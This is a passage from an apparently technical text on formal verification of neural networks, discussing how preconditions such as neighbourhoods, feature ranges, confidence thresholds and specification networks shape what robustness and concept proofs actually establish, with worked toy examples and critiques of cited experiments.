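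Xie and colleagues tested the property "if the detector outputs 'yes' for class c, the classifier outputs c" on 50 pairs of small networks for traffic signs and 50 for handwritten digits. Their verifier proved it for every traffic-sign pair and found a counterexample for every digit pair except one, on which it ran out of time. They suggest that the low resolution of the traffic signs, 16 by 16 pixels, explains the difference. But the property also holds trivially if the detector never outputs "yes", and they report no check that rules this out. A detector for one class is trained mostly on negative examples, so it could reach high accuracy by always outputting "no". Running pictures of each sign through its detector would show whether this happened.

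Checking whether real pictures satisfy a precondition is a better test than having the solver find any input that does. If only images of static satisfy the precondition, the solver returns one of them, which shows that the precondition is non-empty, but a property proved under it still covers no real pictures.

A property can also hold regardless of its precondition. A network that brakes on every input satisfies "if there is a stop sign, the car brakes", but it is useless for driving. Replacing the precondition with one that every input meets reveals this. If the property still holds, the car brakes whether or not there is a stop sign.

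### Circular preconditions and shared errors

A precondition that admits many images can still make the proof uninformative if it selects the inputs that the network already handles well. In the extreme case, P is the postcondition itself, and the property becomes "for every x with Q(f(x)), Q(f(x))", which is true of any network, even an untrained one.

The set of inputs that give a desired output is called the *preimage* of that output. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, approximate it with boxes in the input space. They label sampled inputs by running the network, train decision trees to separate inputs with the desired output from the rest, and keep a box only if all the samples checked inside it have that output. They aim to locate the regions where a network is safe or unsafe, which helps with debugging.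 If an analyst took the safe boxes as a precondition, the property would hold almost by construction.

Most circular preconditions are less obvious. Geng and colleagues record which hidden units are typically active for a class and use this *neural activation pattern* as the precondition. They prove, for example, that certain misclassifications never happen for inputs that match a given pattern. Matching the pattern doesn't fix the label by definition, so the result isn't a tautology. But a handwritten 7 that the network misclassifies may activate other units and not match the pattern. The same proof could therefore hold for a network that misclassifies many sevens.

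A confidence threshold is less circular. It uses the network's own score to select inputs, but the robustness claim is about what happens after the input changes, which the score alone doesn't determine. A practical advantage of preconditions on confidence or activations is that a deployed system can check whether the proof applies to each input, since the network computes these values anyway.

One way to measure circularity is to split a test set into images the network classifies correctly and images it misclassifies, then count how many in each group meet P. If 95% of the first group and 10% of the second meet P, the proof mostly covers easy cases. Regions built around correctly classified images have a similar bias from the start.

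Using a second network, g, for the precondition removes the direct circularity, but the two networks may make the same mistakes. Suppose the driving network f fails to brake for 4% of stop-sign pictures and the detector g misses 5% of them. If their errors are unrelated, g detects the sign in 95% of the pictures on which f fails, and each of those is a counterexample that a verifier could find. But if g misses every picture that f fails on, the precondition excludes all of f's failures, and the verifier could prove the property even though f still fails to brake for 4% of stop-sign pictures.

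Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the specification network on different data, preferably with a different architecture and training settings. This should help against errors caused by a gap in the data, such as a lack of signs photographed at night. It helps less when the picture itself is hard to classify, for example when snow covers most of the sign.

### Formal explanations under domain constraints

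Preconditions also affect formal explanations of single decisions. Such an explanation lists input features that together guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. The list must be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature loses the guarantee. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, study how these lists change when some inputs cannot occur.

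The function f = a AND b outputs 1 when both a and b are true. Neither feature alone guarantees this output, because the other could be false, so the explanation needs both. If inputs with a true and b false are impossible, then a alone is a complete explanation, because b must be true whenever a is. The feature b alone still isn't, because an input with a false and b true remains possible.

An explanation amounts to a property whose precondition is "the input has these feature values" and whose postcondition is "the output is 1". A domain constraint narrows the precondition by removing inputs from it. Any list of feature values that guaranteed the output before still does, and a shorter list may now be enough. Gorji and Rubin prove that every explanation found without the constraint contains one that is valid with it, so the shortest explanation never gets longer.

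The result depends on how the analyst treats the excluded inputs. Gorji and Rubin count them as having the output that needs explaining, so they can't be counterexamples to an explanation. In the example, this makes f equal to a. If the impossible inputs were given the output 0 instead, f would stay a AND b and the explanation wouldn't get any shorter. In general, an explanation under that second convention also has to establish that the input is possible.

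This was tested on a decision tree, trained on clinical trial data, that predicts how patients recover from head injuries. The tree takes one yes/no input for each category of variables such as age group and pupil response. Its input space therefore includes patients with two age groups or none, which are ill-formed inputs in tabular data rather than images. For one patient, the only explanation without constraints had four conditions, two of which excluded age groups 6 and 7. Requiring each variable to have exactly one category produced a second explanation with only three conditions, one of which placed the patient in age group 1. This explanation applies to fewer people than the first. When impossible patients counted as negative cases, the explanation had to give the patient's category on five variables and rule out the other categories.

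Constraints can also increase the number of explanations. For one finished game of noughts and crosses, a decision tree's classification had 8 explanations without constraints, 11 once no square could hold both symbols, and 46 once the players also had to take turns. Some of the new explanations relied on the rules of the game to infer who must have won, so an analyst who ignored the rules would have missed them.

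All of this assumes that the excluded inputs cannot occur. The software that encodes the data can guarantee this for the age groups. Another of their examples is two drugs that doctors never prescribe together, so the explanation "drug A and not drug B" shortens to "drug A". That constraint depends on medical practice, and if a doctor prescribes both, the shorter explanation may no longer guarantee the output.

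The same applies to images. In the toy classifier, if the top two pixels of real pictures always have the same brightness, a white top-left pixel alone guarantees the label "truck". Without this constraint it doesn't, since (1, 0, 1, 0) gets the label "cat". A failing camera can produce static, so an explanation that excludes static inputs holds only while the camera works.

### Weighting inputs instead of excluding them

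A precondition gives equal weight to every input that meets it and excludes the rest, whereas a probabilistic property weights each input by how likely it is. The property "for all x that meet P, Q(f(x))" becomes "an input drawn from distribution 𝒟 satisfies Q(f(x)) with probability at least 1 − η", where η is the failure rate the analyst accepts. The analyst doesn't need a precondition to exclude static, because a realistic distribution gives it almost no weight.

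Mangal, Nori and Orso, in *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, argue that global properties of neural networks should be probabilistic. Training is a random process, so a network is very unlikely to behave correctly over its entire input space. They consider it reasonable to call a network robust if robustness fails only on very unlikely inputs. Under this definition, a single counterexample doesn't refute robustness, and an analyst doesn't need to prove it for every input.

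The simplest test is to draw inputs and count violations. If n independent draws produce none, the analyst can be confident at level 1 − δ that the failure rate is below η once

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − η).

Here δ is the accepted chance of error, not a confidence threshold as before. It takes 459 draws to be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 4.6 million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. Mangal, Nori and Orso therefore propose combining sampling with the symbolic methods that verifiers use.

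The answer also depends on the choice of distribution. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) measure the *violation rate*, the share of inputs meeting P that violate the property. In one example, a small network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 and should never give a negative output. An ordinary verifier would return one counterexample. On a grid with steps of 0.01, they count 8,951 violations among 10,201 points, a rate of 87.7%. The rate is far more informative than one counterexample, but exact counting is even harder than ordinary verification.

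The violation rate is a probability only if every input in P is equally likely. That assumption may be tolerable for two physical quantities within known limits, but it is poor for images, because static would dominate the count and failures on real pictures would hardly affect it. The analyst needs a distribution over pictures, but nobody can write that down, just as nobody can write down D. In practice, a sample of collected images has to be used instead.

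Weighting by probability can also hide failures on rare inputs. Suppose a car accelerates whenever its camera delivers a white frame, and one frame in 100,000 is white. The network could still meet a requirement to handle 99.9% of frames correctly, but at 30 frames per second a white frame would arrive about once an hour on average. An attacker makes the problem worse, because they can choose an input that would almost never occur naturally. A universal claim covers such an input if the input satisfies P.

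The two kinds of claim can be combined. In the CIFAR-10 contest result described earlier, robustness is a universal claim about all inputs in the neighbourhood of a test image. The share of test images for which the verifier proved robustness is a statistical estimate for new images from the same source. Static does not count towards this estimate, but where robustness has been proved for an image, an attacker cannot change its classification with small changes that stay within the neighbourhood.

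### Whether to exclude ill-formed inputs

The practical reason to exclude ill-formed inputs is that they make uninformative counterexamples. Xie and colleagues tested this on small digit classifiers, using a property that required the network's confidence to exceed a set level whenever it output a given digit. When they searched the whole input space, the counterexamples were often random noise, and they could not find any that resembled the original dataset. They then used a second network to restrict the property to inputs resembling the training data, and the two counterexamples they present are much easier to interpret.

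This is fairly good evidence that exclusion helps with debugging, although it rests on selected images that the researchers judged by eye. They also ran 2,000 tests of the restricted property on digits and traffic signs, with different thresholds and networks, and the verifier found a counterexample in every one, so there is no evidence here that exclusion leads to proofs. The counterexamples aren't surprising, because the networks had not been trained to satisfy the property, but they do mean that noise was not the only obstacle.

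The argument for proving a global property is that it covers every input the network will receive. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that a finite set of neighbourhoods can't practically cover a high-dimensional input space. A property without a precondition also needs no check during operation, and one with a confidence threshold can be checked using the confidence that the network already outputs.

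The toy classifier meets this demand. Its robustness property holds at any threshold above 0.7, and every truck in D has a lead of at least 1.4, so a threshold of 0.8 covers all of them. That threshold also covers the white image, which has a lead of 1 and keeps the label "truck" when its pixels change by up to 0.1. Robustness requires only a stable label, which even an image that shows nothing can have. But the white image violates the claim that anything labelled "truck" has wheels, however stable its label is.

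Including noise in a robustness property still has a drawback. The confidence threshold has to be high enough for the worst array in the whole input space, and that array may not depict anything. In the toy example, it is a grey smudge rather than a truck. If a larger network is unstable on static even at high confidence, the threshold rises, and the proof no longer covers photographs on which the network is robust but only moderately confident. The analyst would then learn more about those photographs from a narrower precondition.

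Whether to restrict the inputs should therefore depend on the claim. For robustness and other claims that compare a network's outputs on different inputs, it makes sense to try the global property first and narrow it only if the counterexamples are noise. For claims about what an image shows, some inputs usually have to be excluded, and these need a requirement of their own, such as a safe response to a white frame.

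## Preconditions written as ranges, neighbourhoods and confidence thresholds

An analyst can exclude static and blank frames from a property without training a second network to recognise valid images. The precondition can allow only small changes to a known image, or only inputs whose internal features stay within the ranges that real images produce. It can also require a minimum confidence from the network itself. These are all simple inequalities, so a verifier can work with them directly.

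### Small neighbourhoods of known images

Local robustness already has such a precondition. For a known image c and a radius ε, the property described earlier is

for all x: if |xᵢ − cᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then f gives x and c the same label.

This version uses the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Analysts also use the L1 distance, which adds up the changes over all pixels, and the L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

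A small neighbourhood excludes static because everything in it still looks like c, but as ε grows the neighbourhood can come to include static. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so at ε = 0.5 the neighbourhood of every image contains the same uniform grey frame. A network that correctly labels a cat image and a truck image cannot be robust around both at that radius, because it gives the grey frame only one label.

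The 2026 verification competition still relies heavily on small neighbourhoods. In at least seven of the 24 main-track benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, every precondition is a neighbourhood of a known image. These seven account for 795 of the 3,373 instances. Their networks range from small vision transformers to VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In some VGGNet-16 instances only one pixel can vary, while in others all 150,528 input values can. According to the proposers of the cersyve control benchmark, most existing benchmarks cover only small sets around data samples or part of the state space.

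Each neighbourhood needs its own proof, and some proofs take a lot of computing time. One of the seven benchmarks comes from an experiment with 60,000 robustness checks on six networks. The verifier reached its 1,000-second limit on 2,994 of these checks, using about 830 hours of computing time without producing an answer.

### When the counterexample has a reasonable label

Even a small neighbourhood can contain images whose correct label is debatable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, show a handwritten 0 that looks a little like a 6. The verifier α,β-CROWN found a slightly altered version that the network labels "6". This violates local robustness, but the altered digit resembles a 6, so a person might accept the label.

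They call such a counterexample a false positive. Their definition uses an *oracle*, an idealised expert who gives each image a set of acceptable labels. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's label is in that set, and a true positive if it isn't. A false positive is therefore spurious because it has more than one defensible label, whereas static is spurious because it has none.

Asking people to judge thousands of images is slow, so Afzal and colleagues replaced the expert with an ensemble of other classifiers, nine for MNIST digits and 13 for CIFAR-10 photographs. A label counts as acceptable if at least three of the nine, or four of the 13, choose it. If no label gets that many votes, they lower the requirement step by step, and if every classifier disagrees, they take the most confident answer.

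They then ran α,β-CROWN on three networks per dataset, using 1,000 randomly chosen images from each dataset. The radius was 0.03 or 0.05 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10. They report that 6.9% of the MNIST counterexamples and 1.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones were false positives. Those percentages match the counts for only one network and radius in each dataset. Across all networks and radii, the counts give 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

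The ensemble is a weak substitute for a person. Afzal and colleagues reviewed the counterexamples for one network per dataset by hand and corrected the ensemble's decisions.

| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the ensemble | 48 | 12 |
| Of these, confirmed by hand | 35 | 8 |
| Further false positives found by hand | 44 | 27 |
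| Corrected false-positive rate | 11.4% | 5.7% |

The rates in the last row follow from the counts. For MNIST, Afzal and colleagues report 12.86%, which doesn't match their numbers. In both cases the ensemble missed more than half of the false positives. Its members were trained on the same kinds of images as the network under test, so they may reject the same unusual digits that a person would accept.

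They also tried a more tolerant property, which keeps the neighbourhood but changes the postcondition. The network may now give x any label that the ensemble accepts for the original image c. If the ensemble accepts both 1 and 7 for c, x is a counterexample only if the network gives it some other label. On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, 3.2% of the remaining counterexamples were false positives. The number of images with a proof rose only from 294 to 307, out of 993 with a recorded outcome.

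The tolerant property can also hide real errors. The acceptable labels are chosen for c, but the verifier applies them to every image in the neighbourhood. If one of those images is clearly a 1 and the network labels it "7", the property no longer counts that as a violation.

False positives make these networks look only slightly less robust than they are. Roughly nine in ten of the MNIST counterexamples were still real mistakes after the manual correction, and the share was higher for CIFAR-10.

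### Ranges of internal features

A neighbourhood covers variations of one picture. Mangal and colleagues wanted a precondition covering a whole class, such as all pictures of trucks, so that they could check claims like "if the output is 'truck', wheels are more strongly present than ears". They had ruled out the whole input space because they would learn nothing from failures on meaningless arrays. They also couldn't describe the set of real images exactly, so they settled for ranges of the network's internal features.

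The network was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, adapted to the RIVAL10 dataset. RIVAL10 contains about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as "wheels" and "metallic". The network classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly.

Mangal and colleagues split the network into two parts. The *encoder* contains almost all the layers and turns an image into 512 numbers, the features. The *head* is a single layer that turns the features into ten class scores, each a weighted sum plus a constant. A precondition on the features lets the verifier analyse the head alone.

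The claims also depend on CLIP's concept scores, but including CLIP's image encoder would have made the verification problem much larger. The researchers instead fitted a linear map that converts ResNet18's 512 features into an estimate of CLIP's 512 numbers for the same image. If w is the vector of features, the estimate is

z = Mw + d,

where M is a matrix and d a constant vector. The strength of a concept with phrase vector q is the cosine of the angle between z and q:

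strength = (z · q) / (|z| |q|).

A cosine isn't a linear function of z, but when the verifier compares two concepts for the same image, both sides contain the same |z|, which cancels. This leaves a linear inequality in the features. The condition that "truck" has the highest score is also linear. An off-the-shelf solver took at most a few seconds for each claim.

They derived their 522 candidate comparisons from the attribute labels. An attribute counts as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant attributes (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and twelve irrelevant ones, so pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons. For formal verification, they kept only comparisons that held on more than 95% of the training images.

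On ordinary test images, the concept scores mostly agreed with common sense. The truck comparisons held at consistently high rates, except for those involving text. But the linear map accounts for only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. In one example, ResNet18 labelled a plane as a ship and CLIP labelled it correctly, yet the mapped vector was also classified as a ship. A violation can therefore come from an error in the map rather than from the classifier using the wrong features.

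### Three ways to choose the ranges

The precondition is a *box*, meaning one range for each of the 512 features. To build it, Mangal and colleagues choose a set S of real images and record the smallest and largest value of every feature:

lᵢ = smallest value of feature i over S,
uᵢ = largest value of feature i over S.

An input meets the precondition if all of its features lie between these limits. The researchers compared three choices of S for each class:

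- **All images given the label.** For trucks, S contains every RIVAL10 image that the network labels "truck", including its mistakes.
- **Only the correct ones.** S leaves out images that the network wrongly labels "truck". The idea is that a network is more likely to satisfy claims about wheels and ears when its label is right.
- **Images with a shared neuron pattern.** The network may recognise different trucks in different ways, so an existing method finds patterns of neuron activity that groups of images have in common. Each group gets its own box, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

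Most comparisons failed somewhere in the larger boxes, so Mangal and colleagues also measured by how much each one failed. They used the solver to find the point in the box where the wrong concept leads by the most, and recorded that lead.

For trucks, the violation was smallest for the claim that "rectangular" is stronger than "patterned" and large for the claim that "wheels" is stronger than "coloured eyes". For both trucks and cars, the boxes built from correctly labelled images had smaller violations than those built from all images with the label. The boxes for neuron patterns had even smaller violations. Different boxes satisfied different claims.

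Mangal and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network behaving better where its labels are right. That may be true, but these results can't establish it, because removing random images from S would also have reduced the violation or left it the same. Removing images can't widen the ranges, and the worst point in a box can't be worse than the worst point in a larger box that contains it. Comparing against random subsets of equal size would show whether correct labels or neuron patterns have an effect of their own.

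Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violation for any claim. Each of these three boxes contains only one feature vector, because its lower and upper limits are equal in every dimension. For each box, the solver was therefore checking one known point, which the researchers could have done by running one image through the network.

They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness, and that violations in larger regions often come from noise inside them. They also tested CLIP itself as a classifier, with ranges centred on each feature's average over a class. These ranges extended between a quarter of a standard deviation and two standard deviations to each side. The solver found a counterexample for every claim at every width. The largest violations were around 0.3 for the narrowest ranges and around 6 for the widest.

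### What a box lets in and what it leaves out

A box records the range of each feature separately, so it loses information about how features vary together. Suppose a network has two features, a and b, and three truck photographs have the values (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The features rise together, but the box allows any value from 1 to 3 for each. It therefore includes the corner (1, 3), although no photograph is near it.

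Now let the strength of "wheels" be a and the strength of "ears" be b − 0.5. In every photograph, "wheels" is stronger than "ears" by 0.5. At the corner (1, 3), "wheels" has a strength of 1 and "ears" has a strength of 2.5, so the claim is false. If the truck score is a + b and every other class scores a constant 1, the label at the corner is still "truck", and the solver reports a counterexample.

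The solver is especially likely to find such corners. When everything is linear, the largest violation occurs at a corner of the allowed region, unless several points tie for it. Here that region is the box, minus any part where the network would choose another label. A box with 512 features has 2⁵¹² corners, or about 10¹⁵⁴, and only a tiny fraction of them can resemble any of the few thousand images that set the box's limits.

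Some of these points may not correspond to any image, because the solver chooses 512 feature values with no guarantee that the encoder can produce them from an array of pixels. A proof over the box is still valid for every image whose features lie inside it. But a counterexample is only a list of features, so an analyst can't look at it and decide whether it shows a truck.

In the small example, adding the constraint a = b would remove the bad corner. With real features, an analyst could limit the difference between each pair to the range seen in the photographs, and the problem would stay linear. But 512 features would need 130,816 extra ranges, and combinations of three or more features could still be unrealistic.

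Other preconditions in the 2026 competition have the same weakness. The safeNLP benchmark turns each sentence into 30 numbers and draws the smallest box around several rewordings of the same sentence. The box can include combinations of numbers that no sentence produces. In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, and the precondition lets each pixel take any value in the range it covers during that movement. The verifier can then combine one pixel's brightness at the start of the movement with its neighbour's at the end.

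A box can also exclude valid images, because its limits come from a finite collection. Suppose the limits for one feature come from n images, and a new image comes from the same source. Ignoring ties, the new image's value is equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 values, so the chance that it falls outside the old range is 2/(n + 1). RIVAL10 has about 2,100 training images per class, so the chance is just under 0.1% for a single feature. If all 512 features varied independently, about 39% of new images would fall outside the box in at least one of them. Real features are correlated, so the true share is probably lower, but it rises quickly as the number of images used to build the box falls, and a box built from one image excludes practically every other image.

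The boxes for CLIP are an even clearer case. Mangal and colleagues intended them to contain many real images of the class. To check this, they generated images from the centre of a box, and those for "car" had recognisable features of cars. This supports only the centre of the box and doesn't show how many real cars fall inside. If each feature followed a bell curve, about 95% of images would be within two standard deviations of the mean for any one feature. With 512 independent features, only about one image in 20 billion would be within the limits for all of them. Real features are correlated, which makes the true share larger, but the experiment did not measure by how much. In the narrowest box, at most about 20% of images could qualify even if all the features were perfectly correlated, and the solver still found counterexamples there.

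Narrowing the ranges doesn't reliably separate pictures from noise, because it can exclude real photographs long before it excludes all the unrealistic inputs. An analyst can at least check at run time whether each new input falls within the ranges, as discussed later.

### Thresholds on the network's own confidence

A confidence threshold avoids the need to collect example images. As described earlier, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the lead over the nearest rival. For class k of a network f, that is

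Cₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − max of fⱼ(x) over all j ≠ k.

If this number is positive, the network gives x the label k. Let p be any change of a chosen kind, such as a rotation by 10 degrees. The network is *δ-globally robust* for class k if

for all x and all allowed p: if Cₖ(x) ≥ δ, then Cₖ(p(x)) > 0.

The smallest δ for which this is true is the *minimal globally robust bound*.

Their tool, VHAGaR, finds the bound by looking for the most confident input whose label can still change. It solves

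maximise Cₖ(x), subject to Cₖ(p(x)) ≤ 0,

where both x and p are unknown. The minimal bound lies just above the answer. The solver has to represent the network twice, once for the original input and once for the changed one, with a yes/no variable for each ReLU in each copy.

VHAGaR uses two shortcuts. First, it identifies units that must behave alike in both copies of the network. If the change blackens a single pixel, for example, every first-layer unit that isn't connected to that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the solver needs only one variable for the pair. Second, it takes up to 10,000 images and random arrays with a wide range of confidences and adjusts them to increase the confidence while ensuring that the change can still alter the label. This gives the solver a good starting value. If the solver runs out of time, it still returns a lower and an upper limit for the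 bound.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with between 20 and 2,077 neurons on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. With a three-hour timeout, the average gap between the two limits was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou, an earlier verifier they had adapted to the task. VHAGaR was also about 130 times faster. These networks are much smaller than ResNet18, but the property covers every possible input rather than one neighbourhood.

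The tool can also compute a separate bound for each wrong label. When a black square of 5 by 5 pixels covers part of the image, one MNIST network cannot mistake a "5" for a "0" if its confidence exceeds 13, but a confidence of 2 is enough to rule out "4". An analyst who considers one mistake more dangerous than another can use these separate bounds.

### Why a confidence threshold does not remove noise

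Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen deliberately include meaningless noise, because a proof for all inputs that the network classifies confidently also covers the pictures among them. This reasoning is sound, but the noise can raise the confidence bound so high that the proof covers no pictures.

The next table gives their results for an MNIST network with 550 neurons, averaged over pairs of classes. The percentages are shares of the highest confidence any input can reach. On this scale, the most confident image in the MNIST dataset reaches 30%.

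| Allowed change | Minimal bound for all inputs | Most confident MNIST image found whose label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Black 5 by 5 square in a corner | 9% | 0% |
| Brightness raised by up to 0.1 | 15–22% | 4% |
| Black 9 by 9 square near the centre | 36% | 9% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.1 | 49–59% | 18% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 80–81% | 11% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93% | 19% |

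For the corner square and the brightness change, the bound is below 30%, so the guarantee covers at least the most confident digits. In the last four rows, the bound is above 30%. Some inputs still meet the precondition, so the property is not strictly vacuous, but on average none of the dataset's images do, so it establishes nothing about them.

When Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested rotation directly on 70,000 dataset images, the most confident image whose label changed had a confidence of 11%. Images between 11% and 30% all kept their labels, but the global guarantee starts only at about 80%. The threshold is that high because of inputs unlike anything in the dataset. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the high bounds for small rotations and shifts counterintuitive, since people barely notice such changes. One likely reason is that shifting a digit by a pixel mainly affects its edges, whereas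 the same shift changes nearly every pixel of a noisy pattern.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because some inputs above it get higher confidence than any dataset image. Across the six networks, the highest-scoring dataset image reached between 29% and 73% of the highest possible confidence, so some valid pixel arrays get between 1.4 and 3.4 times the confidence of that image. These arrays need not be pure static, and a few might look like exaggerated digits. But Hein and colleagues found arrays that still looked like noise and had softmax confidences close to 1, so a high score does not guarantee that the input depicts anything.

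The 73% figure is for the only one of the six networks trained to resist adversarial changes. Such training may bring a network's confidence on strange inputs closer to its confidence on pictures, but this network also differs from the others in size.

In the 2 by 2 classifier from earlier, a truck at half brightness, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), gets the label "truck" with a lead of 2 over the nearest rival label. The image (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) is too bright at the bottom to be a truck, but it gets the same label with a lead of 2.5. Any threshold on the lead that is high enough to exclude this image also excludes the dim truck.

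## Preconditions decided by a second neural network

Limits on pixels, features or confidence can't express the condition that an image shows a stop sign. Xie and colleagues use a second network, which they call a *specification network*, to decide whether an input meets such a condition. An analyst can train one for the purpose or take one from a public repository. Xie and colleagues also suggest that a regulator or a certification body such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks for safety-critical systems.

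### Detectors and autoencoders

The simplest specification network is a detector, such as the stop-sign detector g described earlier. With f as the driving network, the claim is

for all x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

An *autoencoder* serves a different purpose. It is a network trained to output a copy of its input. One part, the encoder, compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and the other part, the decoder, rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so training favours whatever the training images have in common. An image unlike them should come out distorted. If Q is the original claim about f, the restricted version is

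for all x: if d(x, g(x)) ≤ ε, then Q(x, f(x)),

where d is the distance between the image and its copy. Xie and colleagues use the largest difference at any pixel. A detector limits the claim to one kind of object, while an autoencoder limits it to anything that resembles the training data.

### One query for both networks

The verifier has to reason about both networks at once, because they receive the same image. Xie and colleagues translate each network into a formula in the way described earlier for constraint solving, which gives φ_f for f and φ_g for g. Both formulas use the same variables for the pixels. If A is the condition on g and B is the required output of f, the solver receives

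φ_f and φ_g and A and not B.

The property holds if and only if this combined formula is unsatisfiable. The pixel values in any solution form a counterexample.

The toy classifier shows how this works. Its scores for an image (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) are T for truck, C for cat and S for ship. Suppose a truck detector outputs "yes" when the top two pixels add up to more than 1.5. To check that every image the detector accepts gets the label "truck", the solver looks for pixel values between 0 and 1 such that

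Let T = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃, C = x₁ − x₂ + x₃, S = x₃ + x₄, and h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5). The conditions are that h > 0 and that either C ≥ T or S ≥ T.

If x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, then T is above 2, while S is at most 2 and C is below 1.5. There are therefore no counterexamples, and the property is true. If the detector's threshold were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the solver would find (0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), an image with grey pixels above white ones, which the detector accepts and the classifier labels "ship".

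Xie and colleagues implemented this on top of the verifier Marabou. They extended its input language to several networks, added a record of which variable belongs to which network, and changed how it reports counterexamples. They left the core of the solver almost unchanged. Verification becomes harder because the solver must handle the ReLUs of both networks. Two networks with 30 hidden units each have up to 2⁶⁰ combinations of ReLU states, compared with 2³⁰ for one network.

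### The 2,200 verification tasks

Xie and colleagues tested three properties on MNIST digits and on ten of the 43 classes in GTSRB, a collection of photographs of German traffic signs.

- **Detector:** if g detects class c, then f outputs c.
- **Autoencoder:** if g reconstructs the image to within ε and f outputs c, then f's confidence is above δ.
- **Agreement:** for every input, the outputs of f and g differ by at most ε.

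The experiments used five sets of trained networks for every class and varied ε between 0.05 and 0.14 and δ between 1 and 20. Each task ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and had a limit of 30 minutes.

| Property and dataset | Hidden units in f | Hidden units in g | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, MNIST | 3 layers of 10 | 3 layers of 10 | 50 | 49 counterexamples, 1 timeout |
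| Detector, GTSRB | 3 layers of 12 | 3 layers of 5 | 50 | 50 proofs |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 counterexamples |
| Autoencoder, GTSRB | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 counterexamples |
| Agreement, MNIST | 3 layers of 20 | 3 layers of 20 | 50 | 50 counterexamples |
| Agreement, GTSRB | 3 layers of 35 | 3 layers of 35 | 50 | 50 counterexamples |

The method therefore gave a definite answer in every task except one, but the networks were tiny. The images were also small, with 16 by 16 pixels for the signs and 14 by 14 for the digits in the autoencoder tasks. Xie and colleagues say they were not trying to test how well the method scales.

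The low resolution of the traffic signs, which the paper suggests as the reason for the 50 proofs, isn't enough to explain them, because the other two properties failed on signs of the same size. Low resolution may still have helped with the detector property, where the digits had their full 28 by 28 pixels. Repeating the detector tasks with digits shrunk to 16 by 16 would test this. A detector that never outputs "yes" would also produce the 50 proofs.

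The autoencoder property is less demanding in one way than its description suggests. Xie and colleagues describe it as requiring a correct and confident classification. But the formula has the label c in its "if" part, so a confidently wrong label doesn't violate it. In another way it is very demanding. They define confidence as

conf = y_c − (sum of the other scores) / n,

where y_c is the score for class c and n is the number of outputs. If the winning score is 5 and all others are 0, the confidence is 5 and the property fails for every δ from 5 to 20. Whether a threshold is reasonable therefore depends on how large the network's scores usually are. Some of the 2,000 counterexamples could be ordinary pictures with moderate scores.

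### When the second network is wrong

A detector's two kinds of error affect a proof differently. In the toy example, the detector outputs "yes" for a white frame, which contains no truck. This doesn't weaken the proof, which also establishes that the classifier labels the white frame "truck". The detector outputs "no" for the truck at half brightness, whose top two pixels add up to only 1, so the proof doesn't cover that truck.

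The same applies to the stop-sign claim. Once the verifier has proved it, the driving network can fail to brake for a sign only if the detector misses that sign. So if the detector misses 5% of stop-sign pictures, the driving network fails on at most 5% of them. But measuring that rate requires labelled pictures of stop signs, and the analyst could run the driving network on those directly. The proof is more useful for images that nobody has collected. An attacker who alters a picture of a sign so that the car doesn't brake must also make the detector output "no".

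False alarms matter more when the verifier finds a counterexample, because the counterexample may be static or a white frame that the detector misclassifies as a sign. Xie and colleagues show example images only for the autoencoder property and its unrestricted version, so we can't tell from their results how many of the 49 counterexamples to the detector property on MNIST resemble digits.

If the precondition uses an autoencoder, an ill-formed input passes when the autoencoder reproduces it accurately. Static is hard to reproduce because a short latent vector can't record hundreds of unrelated pixel values, but a white frame is easier because it has only one brightness value to record.

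### Why a white frame can be easy to reconstruct

Suppose that in all the training trucks of the 2 by 2 world, the top two pixels are equally bright and so are the bottom two. An autoencoder with two latent numbers can copy these trucks perfectly by storing the average of the top row and the average of the bottom row. The decoder then gives both pixels in a row their average. With ε = 0.1, the precondition has these effects:

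| Image | Reconstruction | Largest error | Meets the precondition | Is a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim truck (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Unevenly lit truck (1, 0.7, 0, 0) | (0.85, 0.85, 0, 0) | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Static (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | No | No |
| White frame (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | Yes | No |

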